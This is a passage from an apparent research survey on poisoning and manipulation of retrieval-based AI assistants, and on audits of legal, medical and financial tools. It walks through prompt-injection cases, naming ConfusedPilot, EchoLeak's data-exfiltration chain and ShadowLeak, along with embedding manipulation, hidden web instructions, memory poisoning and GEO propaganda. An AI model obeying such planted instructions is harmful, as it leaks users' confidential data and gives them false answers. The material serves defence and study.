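| Written in words ("fifteen thousand five hundred dollars") | 3 of 3 |
| As a percentage of last year's amount ("103.3%") | 16 of 16 |
| Shortened ("$15.5K") | 24 of 24 |
| Look-alike digits, "increased by", split across sentences, or in a footnote | 0 of 96 |

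Of the 139 attempts, 43 (31%) got through, all because the patterns failed to find the number. Whenever the patterns found it, the comparison caught the change. Patil argues that these rewordings would also make a model less likely to repeat the false figure, but gives no measurements. Current models are unlikely to have trouble reading "$15.5K", though.

The first version offered a general defence based on signed origins. The narrower revised version drops the formula about the attested share, keeps signatures as a barrier against outsiders, and claims success against changes to numbers that also appear in other documents. It does not detect an edit that changes "must" to "may" or deletes an exception.

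It also relies on a timetable. Tax figures change every January, but the bank can change its payment limit in any month. A system that blocked any figure contradicting the existing policy would stop the false quick guide, but it would also have stopped the genuine change from £25,000 to £10,000. He points out the same weakness in a manifest of approved documents, which does not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment. A person has to make that decision, and the bank can at least require a second person to agree. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes signed update packages in which one key is enough to add text, but several editors must sign any change to existing text. The bank already requires a second approver for large payments, and it could require one for the policy that sets the limit.

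An insider may be able to manipulate retrieval without changing the text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied small offline devices that receive signed packages containing both text and precomputed embeddings, because such devices compute embeddings slowly. In an earlier test, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. The signature shows who published the package, but not that each embedding belongs to its text. A dishonest publisher can therefore leave harmless text in place and attach an embedding that brings it to the top of the results for a chosen question.

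The device can recompute the embeddings and compare them, but different hardware gives slightly different results, so the check must allow some difference. An attacker can exploit this allowance. If the genuine passage is 40 degrees from the question and the nearest competitor is 43 degrees from it, the attacker only has to turn the competitor's embedding a little more than 3 degrees towards the question to make it rank first. A check that accepts any cosine similarity above 0.998 allows about 3.6 degrees, so it would miss this change.

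Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a tolerance based on the differences they measured between two ways of running the same embedding model, and found that 98% to 100% of questions were open to this attack. On the Raspberry Pi, the attack lowered the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. Their remedy compares coarsely rounded embeddings and then replaces the stored ones with the device's own. It accepted every honestly computed embedding in their samples, but slowed the language model by 23% to 31% while the check ran. The bank has ordinary servers and can avoid the problem by computing all its embeddings itself.

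### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Since some false documents will get through, the bank also needs to find them afterwards. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system called RAGForensics that starts from a question and the wrong answer someone reported. It works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the passages that rank highest for the question.
2. It identifies which of them are responsible for the wrong answer.
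3. It removes those and retrieves again, because other planted texts may move up to fill the gap.
4. It stops when none of the top passages is suspect.

This finds every planted text that ranks for the reported question without searching the whole corpus, but someone first has to notice that the answer is wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tried to remove that requirement. Their method, TRACE, finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the model's answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages, and those words are often the attacker's answer. In a comparison on three models, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks that used five planted texts per question, while RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. TRACE took about one second per question, against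 five to nine for RAGForensics on two of the models. It identified the planted answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO and in at least 70% on HotpotQA.

TRACE responds to agreement between documents, so it can raise false alarms when honest documents agree. With settings that balanced missed attacks against false alarms, it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary questions, and 39% in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the same answer. It would also tend to miss the one-document attacks, because nothing recurs in them. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services do not usually provide.

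Provenance records make either method more useful. If RAGForensics identifies the quick guide as the cause of a £50,000 answer, an inventory entry shows who added the file and when. The bank can then look for everything else that person added, including files that have not yet caused a complaint. If the insider edited the real policy, the bank also needs the earlier version and its hash to establish when the figure changed.

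### What the defences cost

Setting up the figure check is a bigger burden than running it. Patil estimates that the check adds about 7 milliseconds of computing time per document and 8 per question. But someone had to write 120 text patterns for US tax and benefit documents and enter the dates when each agency changes its figures. The bank would need patterns for its own documents.

Strict checks also block answers to honest questions. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) summarises a method called Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches a signature and a cryptographic proof to every passage and gives no answer unless all the passages behind a claim pass verification. That is reasonable for a question about a payment limit, but when only an unsigned document can answer a question, employees get no answer and may ask a colleague or guess.

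*Old documents are the hardest case.* A bank may hold decades of contracts and procedures that have no digital signatures. Excluding them makes the assistant less useful, but admitting them unsigned means relying on files whose origin no one has checked. Signing them all in one batch would reveal later tampering, but it would also give a valid signature to any false file already among them. A more careful approach is to have each document's owner review it before signing, starting with those that set limits, prices or duties. Liu and colleagues also have a committee of experts score each document before use, with cryptography to keep the individual votes secret. They state that a high score shows the committee's endorsement, not that the document is true.

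The bank also has to decide which departments may sign which documents, withdraw a signing key when its holder leaves or someone steals it, and then review everything signed with that key. If the head of Payments Risk leaves and no one transfers the right to sign, the next change to the limit will have no valid signature, and a strict system will go on giving employees the old limit.

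## Security flaws and manipulation found in deployed systems

Laboratory tests show what an attack can do to a system that researchers built themselves. Evidence from deployed products varies in strength. Security researchers have attacked commercial assistants to show that it can be done, vendors have fixed flaws before any known abuse, and companies and propagandists have placed text where AI systems will find it. Only this last group was trying to change answers for its own ends, and it works mostly on the open web, outside the document collections of banks and hospitals.

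### ConfusedPilot: a colleague's false report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. Their attacker was an employee who could save a file to the company's shared drive but not edit anyone else's documents. In their example, a regional manager's report showed fleece jacket sales rising by 25% to 65%. A saleswoman then shared a fake report with a similar title, saying that sales had fallen by the same percentages and that the company was closing its operation in the region.

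When a sales director asked about the jackets, Copilot retrieved both the fake report and the genuine one, since both matched the question. It gave both accounts and linked to both documents, so the director could see the conflict. The researchers then added a sentence to the fake report saying it took precedence over all other documents, and Copilot gave only the false account. Adding a request not to cite the document removed the link to it, and adding a line marking the content as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer at all, even from the genuine report.

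At the bank, a plain "quick guide" might lead to an answer containing both £10,000 and £50,000, and adding one line to the guide might remove the £10,000 from the answer. Plain false statements did more damage in the laboratory tests, but a worked example has no success rate to compare with theirs.

After the fake was deleted, Copilot kept repeating its false figures for a time, with a link to the deleted file, because it answered from an index that it refreshed only periodically. The director might also have copied the figures into a memo, which Copilot would then have indexed. A bank that traced a wrong answer to its source could find an honest manager's memo and a dead link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues recommended stronger checks on documents, stricter access rights and better management of the stored copies.

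### EchoLeak: an email from outside

EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, let a stranger do harm with a single email. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot, but it read like an ordinary business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions did not catch it.
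2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot could read the employee's mailbox as well as internal files, so its search could return the outside email alongside confidential documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed the format of this one.
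4. The employee's screen loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, with the details in it, to the attacker. Copilot accepted images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside content on request.

The employee did not click anything. The email told the model not to mention the email, so the only visible sign was something like a broken image. *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page by the firm's research team, Aim Labs, lists what could have leaked: the whole chat history, any files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The attack damaged confidentiality, but it began with an integrity failure, because the system gave a stranger's text the same standing as the organisation's own.

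Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. A CISA assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, but only the researchers who found it are known to have carried it out.

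Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores assume that the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by the victim.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Stripping links blocks one way for data to leak. Excluding outside email deals more directly with the cause, but it would also hide legitimate messages from Copilot, such as a supplier's notice of a changed delivery date. Reddy and Gujral suggest a middle course, in which the system labels outside text and tells the model never to obey commands in it, though this works only to the extent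 that the model follows the instruction.

Similar flaws have appeared since. ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, also began with hidden instructions in an email. The feature could read a Gmail inbox and browse the web, and in every repeated test it sent private data to an address the researchers controlled. Because the request left from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have shown no sign of it. Microsoft has published notices of two more Copilot flaws that could disclose information, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*, both of which it had already fixed itself. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a kind of problem "you 'solve'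 and move on".

### Websites written for AI systems

An outsider can reach many organisations at once by publishing where all their assistants search, such as on the web. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the sites exist partly to get this material into chatbots' answers. They call the practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

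Estimates of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots differ widely. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later that put 13 questions to each of four chatbots, four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, though about a third of the other 30 presented the claim as one side of a dispute. The researchers fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false.

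The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that only the Pravda sites covered. The study used only 13 questions, but its explanation fits the finding by De Stefano and colleagues that extra genuine documents protect an answer. The explanation does not rule out intent. A propagandist has good reason to choose a subject that no one else has covered, and the researchers accept that someone may create a void on purpose.

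Leaked plans offer better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that Bloomberg reviewed 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions. The documents describe a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. They do not show whether the effort succeeded.

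A later test found more uncritical answers. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers at the British think tank Demos questioned five models in three languages about 50 false stories from a sanctioned Russian front posing as a human rights organisation.

| How the answer treated the story | Share of answers |
|---|---|
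| Rejected or debunked it in some way | 52% |
| Discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Repeated it uncritically, endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |

These shares come from questions based on the front's own stories, so ordinary users would see such answers far less often. OpenAI replied that it had offered the tested model only to developers and had since retired it. Mistral pointed out that the researchers had used its bare model, not its finished assistant.

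Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing online content so that AI systems will cite it. It has honest uses, but it can also be used for commercial deception, as China's state broadcaster demonstrated in March 2026 with a smartwatch that did not exist. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider used openly sold software to generate fake material about the watch. More than ten fake articles were enough for two AI models to rank the watch highly within days, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

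In the same article, an executive in the GEO business told Caixin Global that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors meet before earnings announcements. The vendors look up how AI systems currently answer investors' likely questions, then publish material that favours the company's version. They charge around 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the results will see that version. The guarantee is an untested sales claim. But a forecasting system that searches the news widely, like those Zhang and Stadie attacked, could well retrieve such articles, whose authors would need no access to the investor's systems.

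A single web page can shape AI answers when nobody else has written about the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist, Germain, describes using a personal website to publish an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Criminals' websites have also appeared in AI answers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that when someone asked an AI-assisted search for the official website of Kohl's, a US department store, it recommended a fake shop that could steal payment details.

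### Instructions hidden in web pages, CVs and bids

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues report the largest count of hidden instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 15,387 instructions, about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser does not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorts the instructions by apparent purpose, with some in more than one category.

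| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or internal instructions | 13 | 10 |

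Most of the people who wrote these instructions wanted to annoy automated visitors or keep them out. About a tenth of the instructions were meant to change an answer in the writer's favour, and almost none were meant to steal data.

Few of the instructions would have worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, which helps a model separate the main text from comments and labels, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Retrieval systems commonly convert pages to plain text at ingestion, so they may lose this protection.

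The researchers found 48 instructions, spread over 40 public web pages, that promoted a job candidate to AI screening software. This count is a poor measure of how common the practice is, because applicants usually send their CVs straight to employers, where a web search cannot find them. Some recruiters also use hidden instructions to catch applicants who let an AI agent fill in the form.

In Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making*, Matthew Sutton of the AI company Advai describes how a bidder could hide instructions in a tender document so that an AI summary would favour that bid or ignore its rivals. A public agency that summarises bids with AI would be exposed, since bidders have money at stake and need no programming skill to write such instructions. There is no count of real cases for bids, and Heimann and colleagues likewise found few on record for contracts.

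Google searched the same public web archive and reported in April 2026 that most of the hidden instructions were pranks, promotion or efforts to keep bots away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these were crude. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

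Neither search could have found an attack like EchoLeak, because both started from known phrases and covered public pages. The EchoLeak email avoided those phrases and went to a private mailbox. Google also left out most social media. A false statement that contains no instruction, like the bank's quick guide, would not match any pattern.

### Planted memories

Memory poisoning means getting a false or self-serving entry into the memory that some assistants keep between conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents companies doing this to customers. Their websites had a button to summarise the page with AI that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

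Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. One came from a financial blog that wanted to become the assistant's preferred source on finance and cryptocurrency. All 31 were genuine businesses, and the idea spread quickly because there are free tools for building the buttons. An analyst at the bank who clicked one in January could get a slanted comparison of suppliers in March without realizing that the click had caused it.

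The 50 requests were attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations still come from researchers. His claim carries some weight because security companies have little to gain from playing down a threat. It is also compatible with Microsoft's finding if self-promotion by ordinary businesses does not count as an attack.

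According to the same article, abuse would be hard to detect. A web page or email that the assistant reads during normal work can plant the memory, so there may be no malicious program or stolen password for security software to find. The effect may appear weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker, so a test confined to one session would miss it. Filtering the memory might not help either, since Karunanidhi's screening step missed every plain false sentence.

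### How often real attacks happen

A disclosed flaw proves that an attack was possible on one product at one time. It gives no rate, and the number of publicly known cases may lie far below the number that occur:

known cases = successful attacks × share that someone notices × share that the organisation makes public

A short list of known cases doesn't show whether attacks that corrupt answers are rare or common, because no one has measured how often victims notice them or how often those who notice go public. If 200 attacks succeeded in a year, victims noticed 10% of them and a fifth of those victims went public, four cases would be known. If victims noticed 90% and half of them went public, 90 would be known.

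Few cases are likely to be noticed. Ding and colleagues found that readers seldom check citations. A reader who does spot an error may blame the model, since language models also make mistakes without tampering. The file's disappearance in ConfusedPilot and the request for silence in EchoLeak would both have removed evidence that a person was responsible.

Still, the fact that attacks are hard to detect doesn't mean that many go undetected. Thefts of money or data tend to be discovered eventually, and when Google's researchers searched the public web for attacks, they found mostly pranks and crude experiments. Attackers also have easier options than manipulating a workplace assistant, such as sending an ordinary phishing email that asks for a password.

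None of these disclosures and measurements identifies a bank, hospital, law firm or public agency whose assistant gave its staff a planted answer. The finance, health and law businesses that Microsoft found were planting requests themselves, and Microsoft could count their attempts because the requests travelled as links in email that its software scans. A false payment limit on a bank's shared drive would leave no trace outside the bank, so counting such cases would have to start with the bank's own records of what its assistant retrieved and who put it there.

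## Audits and surveys: wrong, outdated and withdrawn sources without an attacker

An assistant can give a wrong answer from its documents even when no one has tampered with them. It may retrieve an old policy, miss the right one or misread a correct passage, and a bank employee cannot tell from the answer "£25,000" which of these happened. Auditors measure how often such errors occur by asking finished products questions with known answers. Some of the most careful audits cover legal research tools.

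### The Stanford audit of 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products from the two companies that dominate legal research in the US. LexisNexis makes Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters makes Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Both companies had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

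The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools fail:

- 80 were general research questions, including problems from bar exams.
- 70 depended on the court or the date, for example because a later decision had overruled a case.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
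- 22 contained a mistaken belief about the law.

They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly sourced. Refusals, and correct answers with no source for a key point, counted as incomplete. A separate grader who had only the written criteria agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

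This definition is stricter than the faithfulness scores developers often use. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong state and summarises it correctly, the answer is faithful to its source, but Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
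| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows that Ask Practical Law AI had a low error rate mainly because it answered so few questions fully. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error, and one error was enough for an answer to count as wrong. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without search.

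Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. They do show that retrieval had not removed the problem, although the advertising suggested it had. The rates are also historical, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

### Errors of retrieval, authority and reading

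The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare each wrong answer with its sources and infer why it was wrong. Some errors had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause, as a share of each tool's hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (overruled, or from the wrong court, place or statute) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
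| The model misread or misreasoned from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. A search based on similarity can easily confuse the two.

Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited as support the decision that overruled that case. The cited decision was real and on the right subject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should ask whether a source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court, and whether it still has legal force.

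A more difficult example came up in a trial run before the main test. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, which only described *Casey* and which no court had overturned, so LexisNexis showed a positive status symbol beside the citation. A status attached to a whole document, like the "in force until" field in the bank's inventory, does not cover every rule the document mentions. A staff training manual could be in force and still quote the 2023 payment limit.

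Westlaw had a different problem. In numerous answers, it stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag, which would remove the reader's best clue that the rule was doubtful. If the bank filters out withdrawn policies, it should do so before the model reads them, because removing them from the citations afterwards leaves the old limit in the answer.

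Legal research tools can misread the sources they retrieve. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in content they made in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. In several other answers, the tool stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Better records of origin and validity would not prevent these errors, because the model already had a genuine, applicable source.

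A lawyer can find such mistakes only by reading the cited case. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender says that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. One lawyer's account cannot show how common the error is, but the Stanford team found the same kind of error.

### What later legal audits found

Later audits used different tasks from those in 2024, so comparing their rates does not show whether the tools have improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of legal AI research, notes that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

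The most favourable results come from *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. The study compared three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and practising lawyers working without AI on 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

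The tools differed more in their sources than in their accuracy. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authorities. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest material, probably because it searched the open web while many legal tools use only their own databases. A closed corpus keeps out planted web pages, but its owner has to keep it up to date. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions.

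The products tested may be better than average, because vendors had to agree to the test and could withdraw before publication. Some participants are also Vals AI customers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that none of the market leaders was included.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Stanford's successor to its 2024 audit, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the market leaders' tools for surveying the law of all 50 US states at once. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule on unemployment insurance. They took the correct answers from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months each year compiling by hand. They also tested STARA, a Stanford research system that adds definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each provision before a model reads it.

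| System | Correct answers | Share of existing rules it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw answered "yes" far too often, frequently based on a law about a related subject. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave the other systems, which may explain some of its errors. Lexis+ AI's answers also varied with how many states the user searched at once. On 24 test questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers searched three states at a time instead of all 50, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A firm reconstructing such an answer later would need a record of how the states were searched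 as well as the question.

### Expired rules and an incomplete official list

Afane and colleagues checked all 181 cases in which STARA had reported a rule that was missing from the official tables. The tables had wrongly omitted the rule in 135 of them, and counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. California's entry, for example, listed financial hardship as the only reason the state would not reclaim an overpayment, although the statute contains others. A corpus that included these tables would contain a genuine, current and official document with dozens of omissions.

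The commercial tools did not get the same full check. In a sample covering three questions, 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw turned out to be correct. But a full correction might not raise their scores, because any rule that both the tables and a tool had missed would count as a new error for the tool.

Two of STARA's remaining mistakes involved laws from the wrong state, and 44 were errors of reasoning. Many of the 44 concerned expired rules that are still printed in the current code. For example, Michigan's code contains a benefit rate of 67% of after-tax weekly wages that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported this as the state's method. The researchers consider the error partly their own, since their question did not specify whether expired rules counted.

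Removing old documents would not solve this, because the expired sentence is in the latest version of the law. The bank's current policy could have the same defect if it kept a section on payments approved before July 2025. If the system split that section into passages and separated the dated heading from the £25,000 figure, the model would have no indication that the figure had expired. To catch this, a document inventory would need end dates for individual sections.

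### When the right source is missing

When a search returns nothing that answers the question, the model has to recognise this. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this ability with 5,314 extracts from US court opinions. Each extract cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose that case's holding (the point it decided) from a list that included "none of these". In 1,670 of the lists, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

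When the right holding was missing from the options, six text-generating models still picked a wrong one, at rates from 38% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini). Demir gave the models the options without any search and used the lowest reasoning setting above none that each model offered, so these figures are not error rates for legal products.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but it rejected 26% of the lists that did contain the right one, compared with under 8% for each text-generating model. Requiring a decision model to agree with Gemini's answer before accepting it halved Gemini's wrong citations and sent the disagreements to a person. For the bank, an unnecessary referral takes an employee a few minutes, while a wrong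 limit could let a large payment through.

Such errors reach the courts, where judges have penalised lawyers for them. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. The tracker gives no error rate because it covers only cases that someone noticed and omits correct filings. Its growth may reflect more use of AI and closer checking as well as more mistakes. Many of the errors came from general chatbots, not legal research tools.

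### Retracted medical papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously flawed. The paper's text usually stays available and the retraction is a separate notice, so a system that has only the original text cannot detect the retraction.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, mostly medical, made up of the ten most cited retracted papers ever and five withdrawn shortly before the study. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. The second column below counts papers for which a tool got all five answers right. The third counts papers that appeared in the overview or list without a warning.

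| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | Recommended without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 and Gemini, each | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS and Consensus, each | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for researchers, and none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such tools search fixed databases that their makers do not regularly update from retraction records. When asked the same question twice, Consensus gave one right and one wrong answer in 19 of 75 cases. OpenEvidence, a medical tool open only to health professionals, covered only some of the papers. It did well on the topic overviews but poorly when asked whether a paper had been retracted.

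With 15 papers, one paper changes a score by almost seven points, so small differences between tools mean little. A tool could also avoid recommending a retracted paper simply by failing to find it. The same problem affects *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked three models one question for each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's figure may be low because it rarely found the papers, not because it recognised them as withdrawn.

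The remedy is simpler for journals than for most organisations. Before it answers, a tool can look up each paper in the retraction records of PubMed (a public index of medical research) or Crossref (a registry of scholarly publications). Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that research tools exclude retracted papers or flag them clearly, and that general assistants flag them, because someone may have a historical reason to ask about them. Superseded clinical guidelines are harder to handle, since a new guideline may replace only some of the old advice. Tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that an assistant that retrieves the old guideline may well repeat it.

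Jamil and colleagues used hospital articles from a dataset that records when each article was published and last updated. A hospital could use those dates to decide which articles to review first, although the dates alone don't establish whether an article is correct.

### Wrong rates and rules in finance and government

In a November 2025 test of public AI tools, the consumer organisation Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a UK tax-free savings account. The figure was a deliberate mistake, as the allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not notice. This does not prove that either tool used an outdated source, because the wrong figure was in the question, but advice based on that figure could lead a saver to break the tax rules. Most of the legal tools in the 2024 audit handled false premises better. Which? also found a reading error, in which Copilot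 cited Which? on a travel question but ignored its advice.

Which? tested six AI tools with 40 questions on subjects such as money, health and consumer rights, according to Business Companion (2025). The tools were public, so the results do not apply directly to assistants that banks build from their own documents. The results still matter to banks because customers bring them answers from such tools. In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, about one in six AI users always or often relied on AI for financial advice.

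Charlie, a chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website, accurately answered two of the Auditor General's six test questions, while other public AI tools accurately answered five, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are too few for a reliable rate. Charlie also followed fixed rules, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its failures are not evidence about retrieval.

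The agency's call-centre agents did badly too, correctly answering 17% of general questions about individual tax and 54% of those about business tax or benefits (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025). Accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score. An AI assistant with a high error rate may therefore still be better than the service it replaces, but an audit of the assistant alone would not show this.

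### How many organisations use these systems

According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or other content, rose from 32 to 282. FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services alone went from 7 to 116. Most of the agencies' generative AI served internal work.

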